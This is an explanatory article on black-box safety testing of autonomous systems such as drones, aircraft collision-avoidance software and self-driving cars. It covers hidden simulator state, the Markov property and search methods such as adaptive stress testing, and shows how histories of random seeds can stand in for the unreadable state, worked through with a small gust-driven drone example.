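# Black-box testing of autonomous systems with hidden internal state, and the use of action histories in place of the state

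## What is a black-box simulator, and what about it is hidden?

In black-box testing, a tester looks for an autonomous system's failures by putting it into situations and watching what it does, without using knowledge of how it works internally. These systems act over time in a physical environment. Self-driving cars are the best known, and researchers have also tested ships that steer around other ships and equipment that warns pilots of possible collisions. Much of this testing happens in simulation, because a failure during a real test can kill someone and a mature system fails so rarely that finding a failure can take a great many runs.

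Formal verification, the main alternative to black-box testing, builds a mathematical model of the system and either proves that no failure can occur or produces an example of one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that it often cannot handle large systems because it has to consider every possible execution. Black-box methods cannot prove that no failure can occur, but they need only a program that runs.

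Sometimes testers get little more than a program they can run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration gave researchers a compiled binary of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The binary kept memory between calls that the researchers could not read. They had to run it inside their own simulation and find encounters in which two aircraft would still come too close.

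### The parts of a simulated test

The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle software or agent whose failures the tester is looking for. The *environment* is everything around it, including roads, weather, other vehicles, the sensors and the body of the vehicle. A *simulator* runs the two together in discrete time steps. At each step, the system under test receives an observation of the environment and responds. The environment then changes, depending on that response and on a *disturbance*, which is a random influence such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's move. A probability model, written by experts or fitted to data, gives the likelihood of each disturbance. The tester leaves the system under test unchanged and varies the disturbances, looking for a sequence that makes the system fail.

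What counts as a failure usually depends on both parts. A rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian concerns the car and the pedestrian, so the tester has to examine them together.

The *state* of the simulator is everything in it at a given moment that affects what can happen next. Lee and colleagues write it as $s_t = [\mu_t, z_t]$, where $\mu_t$ is the state of the system under test and $z_t$ is the state of the environment. Both can contain memory. ACAS X, the system under test, has to estimate the other aircraft's motion by tracking its distance, bearing and altitude, so its running estimate is part of $\mu_t$. The simulated pilots obey a first warning after five seconds and later ones after three, so the warnings they have yet to act on are part of $z_t$. Neither would appear in a list of the aircraft's positions and speeds. The *hidden state* is the part of the state that the tester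 can neither read nor set.

A small invented system, the *gust example*, illustrates these terms and is simple enough for exact calculations. A controller holds a drone in place. At each step, a gust blows with probability 0.1, independently of earlier steps; otherwise the air is calm. The controller keeps a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one with each gust and resets to zero with each calm step. When the counter reaches three, the controller cuts the motors and the drone falls, which is the failure. A run ends with a fall or after five steps. The environment's state is the current wind, and the system's state is the counter, which nobody outside the controller can read.

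### Closed system or closed simulator

Corso and colleagues call a system a *black box* if its model is unknown or too complex for explicit reasoning. A *white box* is a system the tester can describe analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a *gray box* lies in between. By this definition, a system can be a black box even to its makers. Formal methods can check the weights of a small neural network, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for them, so its makers may have to test it from outside even though they have access to every weight.

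The definition concerns the system under test. It doesn't specify how much the tester sees of the simulator around that system, and the literature uses the same words for two rather different situations.

Simulators called black boxes differ in what they hide and in what the tester can control. Sometimes only the system under test is closed, and the tester can read positions and weather from the environment and set the disturbances directly. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) describes a software package that places a black-box system under test in a gray-box environment, which returns the probability of each transition. In other cases the whole simulator is closed. The documentation of AdaStress, another stress-testing package, reserves the term "black-box simulation" for a simulation that reveals none of its environment variables, performs all its updates internally and accepts only a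 random seed (a number that determines the random draws) from the tester. A third package, AST Toolbox, also treats the simulator and the system inside it as a black box, but its search controls the environment's actions.

| | Only the system under test is closed | The whole simulator is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's state | readable | hidden |
| Memory of the system under test | hidden | hidden |
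| Disturbances | the tester sets them | the tester picks seeds, and the simulator draws the disturbances |
| In the gust example | the tester sees the wind but not the counter | the tester sees only whether the drone has fallen |

One reason to close a whole simulator is secrecy. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, a post for general readers, mentions organisations that do not want to expose any aspect of how their system functions. The maritime industry uses a related arrangement, co-simulation, in which several suppliers contribute models of an engine, a rudder or a steering system, and a coordinating program passes values between them at fixed moments. The suppliers can protect their intellectual property by delivering their models as compiled code. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical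 Systems* that this leaves the search with only part of the state.

The other reason is convenience, which can make a simulator a black box in practice even to the team that wrote it. A large simulator is often a collection of modules, each with its own memory, and its state is the combined contents of those memories. Collecting the state in one place would require access to the inside of every module, which would break the separation that makes the software manageable. Lee and colleagues give this as a practical argument for leaving the state where it is.

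Some cases fall between the two columns of the table. Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong (2025) argue in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems via Co-Simulation-Based Optimization* that a co-simulation is not entirely a black box even if all its components are, because the tester can still see how the components connect and which values pass between them.

### The Markov property, and how a hidden state breaks it

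A process has the *Markov property* if its present state and the action chosen now determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so that knowing the earlier past adds nothing. Whether a process has this property depends on how we define its state.

In the gust example, the wind and the counter together form a Markovian process, because the drone's chance of falling at the next step does not depend on how the counter reached its value. The drone falls with probability 0.1 if the counter is at two, and cannot fall if the counter is at zero or one.

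A tester may be able to see the wind but not the counter. When a gust is blowing and the drone is still in the air, the chance of a fall at the next step then depends on something the tester can't currently see. If the previous step was calm, the counter is at one and the chance is zero. If the previous step also had a gust, the counter is at two and the chance is 0.1. The current observation is the same in both cases, but knowing the previous step changes the forecast, so the process is not Markovian for this tester, although nothing about the drone or the wind has changed. A tester with a fully closed simulator has even less information. Knowing only that the drone hasn't fallen in the first two steps, this tester has to put the chance of a fall at the third step at 0.001, the average over all the ways those two steps could have gone. The true chance in that run is either 0.1 or zero.

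The example also shows that being able to observe the environment is not enough to know the simulator's full state if the system under test has a memory. Corso and colleagues define the state as that of the environment and write a simulation step as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the disturbance. The equation holds if the system under test stores nothing between steps, or if $s_t$ includes whatever it stores. It fails if the controller keeps a private counter and the tester reads only the wind.

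The Markov property matters here because many search methods come from the theory of the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of making a series of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s, a)$ for each choice, often with a factor that discounts later rewards. Solving it means finding a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected total reward. In testing, the decision-maker is the tester or the tester's search program. An action is the choice of a disturbance or a seed, and the system under test is part of the world the tester acts on. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST), the method of Lee and colleagues, rewards the search program for reaching a failure and for getting there by likely disturbances.

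A *partially observable Markov decision process* has the same ingredients, plus a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is, given the action just taken and the state it led to. The underlying process is still Markovian, but the decision-maker sees only the observations. The policy must therefore be based on the history of actions and observations so far, or on a summary of that history such as the *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each state the process might be in. Sitorus and colleagues note that the complete history can itself serve as a state, with the drawback that it grows with every step.

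### Random numbers and seeds

Simulators take their chance events from a *pseudorandom number generator*, an algorithm that uses fixed arithmetic to produce random-looking numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same numbers. If every random event in the simulator draws on this generator, a tester who sets the seed at each step controls the chance events indirectly, and the step becomes deterministic. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that this condition holds, and much of what they build depends on it.

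In the gust example, the generator might turn seed 41 into 0.63 and seed 42 into 0.07, and the simulator might count any number below 0.1 as a gust, so seed 41 would produce calm and seed 42 a gust. A tester who picks seeds evenly at random will get a gust about one time in ten, matching the frequency in the wind model, without needing to know that model. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so finding a useful seed doesn't help the tester know where to look for a slightly better one. Moss therefore offers seeds for cases in which the user cannot access the probability distributions or the environment is complicated, and direct sampling of the disturbances for finer control.

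The same seed can produce different disturbances in different states, because the probabilities of the disturbances can depend on the state. Suppose a gust occurs when the number a seed yields is below a threshold, and gusts are more likely after other gusts, so the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in windy weather. A seed that yields 0.15 would then produce a gust in windy weather but not in calm weather.

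### Three questions a tester may ask

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a whole sequence of disturbances, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the run it produces, $\psi$ is the set of runs that satisfy the safety requirement, and $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the likelihood of the sequence under the disturbance model.

*Falsification* is the search for any failure, meaning an $\mathbf{x}$ with $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$. It suits a developer who wants to discover unexpected ways the system can fail.

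*Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failure with the largest $p(\mathbf{x})$. Likelihood matters because in many domains a determined adversary can nearly always force a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, so it reveals little about the quality of the software. A failure that needs only ordinary disturbances is more useful to the engineers.

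The goal of *failure probability estimation* is to find how often the system will fail, $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}]$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one for a failing run and zero otherwise. Acceptance and certification require this number.

The gust example is small enough to answer all three by hand. Four sequences lead to a fall within five steps.

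| Disturbances up to the fall | Step of the fall | Path likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| gust, gust, gust | 3 | 0.001 |
| calm, gust, gust, gust | 4 | 0.0009 |
| calm, calm, gust, gust, gust | 5 | 0.00081 |
| gust, calm, gust, gust, gust | 5 | 0.00009 |

Any one row is enough to answer the falsification question. The top row is the most likely failure. Its *path likelihood*, the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The failure probability is the sum of the path likelihoods in the column, 0.0028, or about one run in 357.

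The last two answers can differ widely. If the runs last a hundred steps instead of five, the likeliest failure is still three gusts at the very start, with a likelihood of 0.001. But the probability that the drone falls during the run is now about 0.085, because the three gusts can come almost anywhere in it. A search that returns the likeliest failure gives the best single example of what goes wrong, but the likelihood of that failure can greatly understate the overall risk. With continuous disturbances, such as wind speed, the path likelihood is a product of probability densities rather than a probability, and it serves to rank failures against one another.

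## Which search methods need to see the state, and which do not?

A tester with a closed simulator has to know what access a search method needs before asking how well it searches. Corso and colleagues sort methods by the information they use, which is more helpful here than sorting them by task. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, sorts by task, covering falsification and failure probability estimation first and then formal methods.

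A search method can access the state in two ways. It can *read* the state by inspecting it after each step, or *set* the state by putting the simulator directly into a chosen state, without running the steps that would lead there. Some methods only need to read the state.

### Methods that use the state

*Rapidly-exploring random trees* (RRTs) come from path planning, where they find a route for a robot through physical space. In testing, the space consists of simulator states, and the route leads from the initial state to a failure. The search keeps a tree of the states it has reached. Each round, it picks a random target state and finds the nearest state in the tree. It then looks for a disturbance that moves the simulator from that state towards the target, usually by trying several, and adds the resulting state to the tree. Because the targets are spread across the space, the tree keeps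 growing into regions it has not visited.

An RRT does not need to set the simulator's state. Corso and colleagues note that if the simulator cannot start from an arbitrary state, the search can reset it and repeat the disturbances along the branch that leads to that state. But the search does need to read the state, because it measures how far each state in the tree is from the target. Suppose the tester in the gust example sees the wind but not the counter. A state with the counter at one and a state with the counter at two then look identical, with zero distance between them, although only the second is one gust away from a fall. The tree also appears to cover the whole space once it contains one windy state and one calm one.

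Even if the tester can read every variable, it may be unclear what "nearest" should mean. Lee and colleagues point out that RRTs were designed for physical spaces, where straight-line distance makes sense, whereas a simulator's state can contain many variables of different types and scales. For example, two states of an aircraft encounter might differ only by 100 feet of altitude, and two others only in whether a simulated pilot is about to climb or descend. If the program stores altitude in feet and the pilot's intention as 0 or 1, the second pair is a hundred times closer together than the first, even though the pilot is about to do opposite things in its two states. Storing altitude in metres changes the ratio to about thirty. Rescaling every variable to the same range doesn't solve the problem, because the tester still has to decide how much a change of intention should count relative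 to a change in altitude.

Distance also doesn't measure how hard it is to get from one state to another. The distance between counter values of zero and two is the same in both directions, but getting from two to zero takes one calm step, with probability 0.9, while getting from zero to two takes two gusts in a row, with probability 0.01. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that replaces distance with an estimate of travel time. Computing that time exactly requires knowing the system's internals, so a black-box tester has to approximate it from simulations or domain knowledge.

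Some path planners have to set the state. A backward version of the RRT begins at a failure and extends the tree towards earlier states. *Multiple shooting* simulates short segments from many random starting states and tries to join them into one run. Both start the simulator in states that no run has yet reached, so they cannot get to those states by repeating an earlier sequence of disturbances.

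*Dynamic programming* assigns a value to every state by working backwards from the end of the run. If the value is the probability of failure, the rule for a state that is not terminal is

$$P_{\text{fail}}(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, P_{\text{fail}}(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. In the gust example with three steps left, this gives 0.001 if the counter is at zero, 0.01 if it is at one and 0.1 if it is at two. Two more rounds of the calculation give 0.0028 for the start of a five-step run, the same figure as adding up the four failing sequences. The program has to try every disturbance in every state, so in a simulator without known equations it must be able to set the state as well as read it. If it sees only the wind, it has a single entry for "gust blowing, three steps left" where it needs two. Averaging over the wind model would fill that entry with 0.019,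 which is wrong for both counter values. Full access doesn't remove every difficulty, since the method scales badly to large or continuous state spaces.

*Q-learning* stores a table of values $Q(s, x)$, one for each pair of a state and a disturbance, and updates them from the results of simulated runs. It doesn't need to set the state, so it can work with a simulator that only resets and steps forward, but it must read the state to look up which value to update and which disturbance currently has the best value. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that still takes the state as input.

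A *feed-forward policy* is a neural network that maps the current state to a disturbance, or to a probability distribution over disturbances, and keeps no memory of earlier steps. If the simulator returns nothing about its state, the network receives the same input at every step, so it always outputs the same disturbance or distribution. That would be enough in the gust example, where the most likely failure is three gusts in a row. But if the controller failed only after a gust, a calm step and another gust, the policy could produce that sequence only by chance. A recurrent network can avoid this limitation because it keeps a memory of earlier steps.

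*State-dependent importance sampling* makes failures more frequent by changing the probabilities of the disturbances according to the current state, then weights the results to correct for the change. Corso and colleagues give the ideal sampling rule for a simulator in which each disturbance leads to a single next state. The rule multiplies the ordinary probability of a disturbance by the failure probability of the next state, then divides by the failure probability of the current state.

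At the start of the gust example, the rule raises the probability of a gust from 0.1 to 0.39. If that gust comes, the probability of a second is 0.92, and if the second comes, a third is certain. Every run sampled this way ends in a fall. The rule looks up how dangerous the current state is, so a tester who can't read the counter can't apply it. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* proposes a state-dependent distribution of this kind for generating failures. This method needs to read the environment's state, even though the thesis has "black-box" in its title.

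### The cost of exposing the state

A team that owns its simulator could, in principle, modify it to support any of these methods. To read the state, the team would have to give every module a function that exports its memory. To set the state, it would have to add a second function that restores this memory, and the restored memories would have to be consistent across modules. For example, a simulated pilot must not be waiting to obey a warning that the collision-avoidance module has no record of giving. The team would have to revise these functions whenever a module changed, and it could not add them to a supplier's compiled module.

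Lee and colleagues avoid the work of exposing the simulator's state by controlling the simulator through seeds, which requires only that the tester can set its global random seed. How much effort this saves depends on the simulator. A small simulator that already keeps its state in one data structure can expose it with almost no effort. In a large one, the work may outweigh the benefit of a better search, especially if the tester also has to define a distance between states.

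### Methods that see only the result of a run

*Random sampling* draws disturbances from the probability model, runs the simulator and records whether the system failed. It works even if the tester can only choose seeds. But it does not use the results of earlier runs, and in the gust example it needs 357 runs on average to produce one fall.

*Whole-run optimisers* put all the disturbances of a run into one vector $\mathbf{x}$. They treat the simulator as a function that takes this vector and returns a cost $c(\mathbf{x})$, such as the miss distance, and search for the vector with the lowest cost.

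- Simulated annealing makes a random change to the vector. It keeps the new vector $\mathbf{x}'$ if the cost falls, and with probability $\exp(-\beta(c(\mathbf{x}') - c(\mathbf{x})))$ if the cost rises. Accepting some worse vectors helps it escape from a dead end.
- Nelder-Mead keeps a set of vectors, one more than the number of variables, and repeatedly tries to replace the worst by moving it through the middle of the others.
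- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the costs seen so far and uses it to choose the next vector, which makes it attractive when each run is expensive.
- The cross-entropy method draws a batch of vectors from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the members with the lowest cost, often the lowest 1 to 20 per cent, and draws again.

Simulated annealing, Nelder-Mead, Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method do not need to see the state, which Corso and colleagues name as their main advantage. But they need control of the disturbances. The first two and the usual forms of Bayesian optimisation rely on similar vectors having similar costs, and the cross-entropy method relies on being able to shift its distribution towards a promising region. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so neither condition holds for a vector of seeds. An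 optimiser also needs a cost that varies among safe runs. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, all safe runs have the same cost.

Treating a run as one vector can make the vector very long. A run of 50 steps with a six-dimensional disturbance at each step has 300 variables. Even if each variable could take only two values, there would be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible runs. Nelder-Mead would need 301 runs to set up its first collection of vectors. Gaussian processes, the usual statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, scale poorly with the number of variables and the number of samples.

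The optimiser also loses information about which beginnings are promising. Suppose a run of the gust example goes gust, gust, calm, calm, calm. The drone survives, but after two steps the counter stood at two. Returning to that point and drawing new disturbances would cause a fall in one attempt out of ten, about 36 times as often as starting afresh. A whole-run optimiser receives only five numbers and a score, which don't show that the first two numbers are worth keeping. Genetic algorithms, which create new vectors from good earlier ones, partly avoid this problem because some of them join the beginning of one run to the end of another. But the ending then starts from a different hidden state and may no longer have the effect that made it useful.

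### Recent methods that vary the start of a run

Some newer methods avoid the long vector by choosing only how a run begins. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) choose the initial configuration of the environment, change nothing after the agent's first move and record whether the agent passes. They designed the method for well-trained agents, whose scores do little to guide a search. For example, in a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns the same reward. The method instead uses the tester's knowledge of what makes a task hard, such as a higher starting speed. It gives priority to hard values but also places tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones, because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. The method cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

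In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on tests of a stand-in agent to predict the probability of failure from each starting state, then correct the network with results from the real agent. Most tests start from states with a high predicted probability of failure. A fixed share is drawn from the ordinary distribution of situations, so that a wrong prediction can't permanently hide a failure. The tester has to set the environment's starting state and observe whether the agent failed, but never looks inside the agent.

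The problem of mixed types also arises when a test input combines different kinds of settings. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) test *world models*, learned models that predict how an environment will respond to a robot's commands. Their program, BasinLens, searches for starting conditions and opening commands that lead to large prediction errors, and it needs only an error score for each input it tries. Because straight-line distance between inputs can mislead, the program also tries replacing one named setting with another permitted value. On a grid of 12,016 inputs with 64 tries per search, it found a sufficiently bad error in 54.7 per cent of searches, compared with 40.6 per cent for a standard form of Bayesian optimisation and 10.9 per cent for random search. The lead over Bayesian optimisation could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$), and standard methods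 remained competitive when the inputs had few dimensions or were all of one kind. The difficulty with distance therefore seems real, but how much it matters in practice depends on the problem.

All three methods save effort by giving up control over most of the run. They can miss a failure that depends on a particular disturbance at step 30, unless some choice of start happens to produce it.

### Search over action histories

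A search over action histories controls the whole run and uses the order of its steps, but does not read the state. It stores the sequences of seeds or disturbances it has tried in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch. If runs through the branch "gust, gust" often end in a fall, the search can make more attempts there without any information about the system's hidden counter. It returns to the end of a branch by resetting the simulator and repeating the same choices.

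To find any failure, the search still needs the simulator to report at least whether one occurred, and a miss distance makes the search faster. Finding the most likely failure also requires the probability of each disturbance.

*Las Vegas tree search*, another method in the survey by Corso and colleagues, also builds sequences of disturbances piece by piece. It starts with long, extreme disturbances and drops a partial sequence once it can show that no continuation would lead to failure. This requires upper and lower bounds on the safety score of an unfinished run, which a simulator that reports only pass or fail cannot provide.

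*Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) compared a tree search over seeds with two methods that ignore the order of steps. The system under test was a trajectory predictor, the part of an aircraft's flight management system that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its radius and angle. Each flight plan had up to 12 sampled waypoints, each with a direction, distance, wind direction and wind speed, or 48 variables in all. Every method had 5,000 runs.

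| Method | Failures found | Run of the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search over seeds | 4,394 | 61 |

The very large difference in the number of failures overstates the tree search's advantage. Once the tree search found a failure, it kept producing variations of it, and many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, so the 4,394 failures represent far fewer separate faults. The times to the first failure are much closer together, and they come from one experiment with each method. The predictor also received each flight plan as a whole and had no feedback from one waypoint to the next. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reusing good beginnings helps a search, but it doesn't test whether an action history can replace a hidden state that changes during the run.

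The table below lists the methods roughly from the most access to the least.

| Method | Access required | Use of sequence | Task served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | read and set the state; disturbance probabilities | works backwards step by step | failure probability |
| Rapidly-exploring random tree | read the state; set it or repeat the branch; choose disturbances | extends earlier runs | falsification |
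| State-dependent importance sampling | read the state; choose disturbances and know their probabilities | adjusts each step to the state | failure probability |
| Q-learning, feed-forward policy | read the state; choose disturbances | chooses step by step | falsification, likeliest failure |
| Simulated annealing, Nelder-Mead, Bayesian optimisation | choose disturbances; one cost per run | none | falsification; likeliest failure if the cost includes likelihood |
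| Cross-entropy method | choose disturbances and know their probabilities; one cost per run | none in its basic form | failure probability, falsification |
| Search over action histories | reset and step with chosen seeds or disturbances; failure report; likelihood for the likeliest failure | reuses shared beginnings | falsification, likeliest failure |
| BasinLens (Shi and colleagues) | choose starting conditions and opening commands; one error score per input | none after the opening | falsification of a world model's predictions |
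| Learned prediction of risky starts (Yang and colleagues) | set the starting state; pass or fail; earlier tests of a stand-in agent | none | falsification |
| Testing guided by task difficulty (Lin and colleagues) | set the starting configuration; pass or fail | none | falsification |
| Random sampling | reset and step; pass or fail | none | falsification, failure probability |

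## How can a history of actions stand in for the state?

A tester who can't read the drone's counter can keep a list of every seed used since the last reset. If nothing else varies from run to run, that list determines the counter's value, even if the tester can't work it out. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) uses this fact in a search that tests the ACAS X binary without access to its memory.

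### The argument and its premises

Let $s_t$ be the simulator's hidden state after $t$ steps, and $a_t$ the action the tester chooses next. Suppose that a reset always produces the same state $s_0$, and that each step applies a fixed function $F$ to the current state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).$$

Before the first step, the history is empty and the state is $s_0$. Suppose the history $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ can lead to only one state $s_t$. Then adding $a_t$ can lead to only one $s_{t+1}$, because $F$ gives a single output for each pair of inputs. By induction, every history leads to exactly one state.

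The tester doesn't need to know $F$ or $s_0$, because the simulator computes the state each time it runs. $F$ and $s_0$ only have to stay the same from run to run. Lee and colleagues write the substitution as $s_t = a_{0:t-1}$ and admit that this abuses the notation. A history is a list of numbers, whereas a state is the contents of a program's memory. The history identifies the state it leads to from $s_0$ but doesn't describe it, and several histories can lead to the same state.

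A search tree needs a label for each node, under which to store results, and a way to return to that node. The history serves as both. Any two runs with the same history have passed through the same state, so the search can average their subsequent outcomes. To return to the state, the search resets the simulator and replays the history.

The substitution also restores the Markov property. A tester who saw only the wind could not tell a counter of one from a counter of two, but "calm, gust" and "gust, gust" are different histories, so a search that labels its nodes by history keeps the two cases separate. The next history is the current one with an action added, and the current history and the action together determine everything the simulator will report. The histories are therefore the states of a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions.

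A history of actions can stand in for the state however far back the simulator's memory goes. Lee and colleagues (2018) allow the system under test to respond to every observation since the start, and allow the environment to depend on every earlier response and disturbance. The first response depends only on the starting observation, the next observation depends on that response and the first disturbance, the second response depends on both observations, and so on. Substituting each expression into the next leaves only the starting state and the disturbances. This is why *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) can let the simulator be non-Markovian.

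The induction needs three premises:

- A reset restores the same starting state every time.
- Every random draw after the reset comes from the tester's actions.
- No other input reaches the simulator while it runs.

The starting state includes anything the simulator draws at random before the first step. In the aircraft simulations, a statistical model picks the aircraft's initial positions, speeds and headings, so each reset within a search must restore the same values. Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, apply the method to wear tests of semiconductor devices. Their simulator draws a device's hidden physical properties at the start of each test. If a reset drew new properties, replaying the old actions would age a different device and end in a different state. To search from several starting states, a tester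 can add the starting state to the label.

The second premise covers all the randomness, including any the tester isn't interested in. Suppose the tester sets the wind at each step, but the sensor errors come from an unseeded random number generator. The same sequence of gusts can then lead to different states, because the controller may respond differently to different readings. A controller that draws its own random numbers causes the same problem unless the tester seeds its generator too.

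A clock reading, a network message or a human at the controls would violate the third premise, because each would add an input to $F$ that the history doesn't record. Real simulators can break any of the three premises, and replay may then end in the wrong state. All three are requirements on the program and don't restrict what it models. For example, the modeled wind can be as random as the designers like, as long as its random numbers come from the tester.

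### The three functions

Lee and colleagues use the term *seed-action simulator* for a program that keeps its state to itself and gives the search three functions:

- Initialize puts the simulator back into its starting state.
- Step takes a seed, sets the random number generator with it, draws a disturbance $x$ from the distribution $p(x \mid s)$ and moves to the next state.
- IsTerminal reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because it has reached the maximum number of steps.

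Step also returns three values: the likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ of the disturbance it has just drawn, a flag that shows whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The search multiplies the likelihoods to get the path likelihood, and uses the miss distance to compare safe runs. The 2015 definition of Step returned only the likelihood and the flag. These are enough to define the problem of finding the most likely failure, but the search can't use them to distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run.

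In both versions by Lee and colleagues, the flag describes the state at the start of the call, before the simulator advances. A failure therefore shows up one call after the step that caused it, and the search has to call Step once more on a run that has already ended. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines the flag for the state after the simulator advances, which avoids the extra call.

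Writing the code that computes these values takes some access to the simulator, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) works out how much. The failure flag and the miss distance can usually come from the outputs of the system under test, which anyone running it can see. The likelihood has to come from the environment, because only the environment's model contains the probabilities. The system under test can therefore stay completely closed, but whoever builds the environment may have to open it up. An organisation that wants to keep the environment closed to the tester as well has to compute the likelihood itself and give the tester only the number.

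Even the likelihood can reveal hidden information. In the gust example, a likelihood of 0.1 means a gust and 0.9 means calm, so a tester who receives likelihoods can reconstruct the wind. The search doesn't use this information; it treats the likelihood as a score, and would work the same way if many different disturbances had the same likelihood.

### Choosing a seed or choosing the disturbance

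An action can be a seed or the disturbance itself. If it is a seed, the seed and the current state determine the disturbance, and the disturbance and the current state then determine the next state. The next state is still a fixed function of the current state and the action, so the induction works for both kinds of action.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give examples of each. To test a program that balances a pole on a cart, the tester chooses the force that disturbs the cart at each step. To test a car approaching a crosswalk, the tester chooses the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors. For ACAS X, the tester chooses seeds, because the simulator combines models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and controlling each of them explicitly would be complicated. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used both approaches on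 one crosswalk simulator. A tree search chose seeds, while a neural network chose the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from which the program drew the disturbances.

A tester who draws seeds uniformly at random gets disturbances that follow the disturbance model $p(x \mid s)$ at every step, without having to know the model. This holds even if the probabilities depend on the state, because the simulator adjusts how it converts seeds into disturbances.

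This also means that rare disturbances stay rare. From any point in a run of the gust example, the tester has to try ten seeds on average to get one gust, whereas a tester who sets the wind directly can choose a gust. If that tester tosses a fair coin between gust and calm at each step, the drone falls in a quarter of all five-step runs, compared with 0.28 per cent for random seeds. This fraction is not an estimate of how often the drone would fall in real wind, but the path likelihood still shows how probable each fall is, so the tester can rank the falls correctly.

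A single seed also sets all the disturbances in a step at once. At the crosswalk, each pedestrian adds six numbers per step, two for acceleration and four for errors in the measured position and speed. If a tester finds a seed that makes the pedestrian swerve in front of the car, they must also accept the sensor errors it produces, even if those have nothing to do with the collision. Choosing the disturbances directly lets the tester keep the swerve and set the errors to zero, their most likely value. Koren and colleagues attribute much of the gap in likelihood between their two searches to such leftover noise, which adds up over a long run. The most likely failure a seed search finds may therefore look less likely than the same collision would without the irrelevant noise.

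Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so a search cannot improve a run by adjusting its seeds slightly. It can only keep the beginning of the run and try new seeds for the rest. A seed search returns a list of integers, which an engineer cannot interpret until someone replays it and records the disturbances and the system's behaviour.

### The gust example as a set of histories

Suppose again that seed 41 gives calm and seed 42 gives a gust. The table shows a run that survives two gusts, followed by a replay of its first two steps with a different third step. The tester can see every column except the last.

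| Call | Likelihood returned | History after the call | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialize | – | empty | 0 |
| Step with seed 42 | 0.1 | 42 | 1 |
| Step with seed 42 | 0.1 | 42, 42 | 2 |
| Step with seed 41 | 0.9 | 42, 42, 41 | 0 |
| Initialize | – | empty | 0 |
| Step with seed 42 | 0.1 | 42 | 1 |
| Step with seed 42 | 0.1 | 42, 42 | 2 |
| Step with seed 42 | 0.1 | 42, 42, 42 | 3 |

The counter returned to two because the history returned to "42, 42". After the last call, IsTerminal indicates that the run has ended, and one more call to Step returns the failure flag. The tester finds a fall without learning that the controller has a counter.

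Multiplying the three likelihoods gives 0.001. No failure can be more likely, because every fall needs three gusts and any extra step lowers the product.

The total failure probability of 0.0028 includes two sequences that end in a fall at step five, one beginning "calm, calm" and the other "gust, calm". Both beginnings leave the counter at zero with three steps to go, so the chance of a fall from then on is the same. Anyone who knows about the counter can treat them as one case, but the search labels them separately and has to learn about each on its own. In 10,000 runs with random seeds, about 8,100 would begin "calm, calm" and lead to about eight falls, while about 900 would begin "gust, calm" and lead to about one. All nine falls are evidence about the same state, but the search can't use the eight from the first branch to learn about the second.

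### Equal states that the search cannot merge

The same history always leads to the same state, but different histories can also lead to the same state. The number of histories per state grows with the length of the run. With five steps, the full tree of gusts and calms has 55 nodes, including the root, but there are only 18 combinations of counter value and step number. With 50 steps, there are $2^{50}$ sequences of gust and calm, or about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, while the counter still has only four values, from zero to three, where three means the drone has fallen. Excluding the sequences in which the drone falls leaves about 19 trillion, spread over three counter values.

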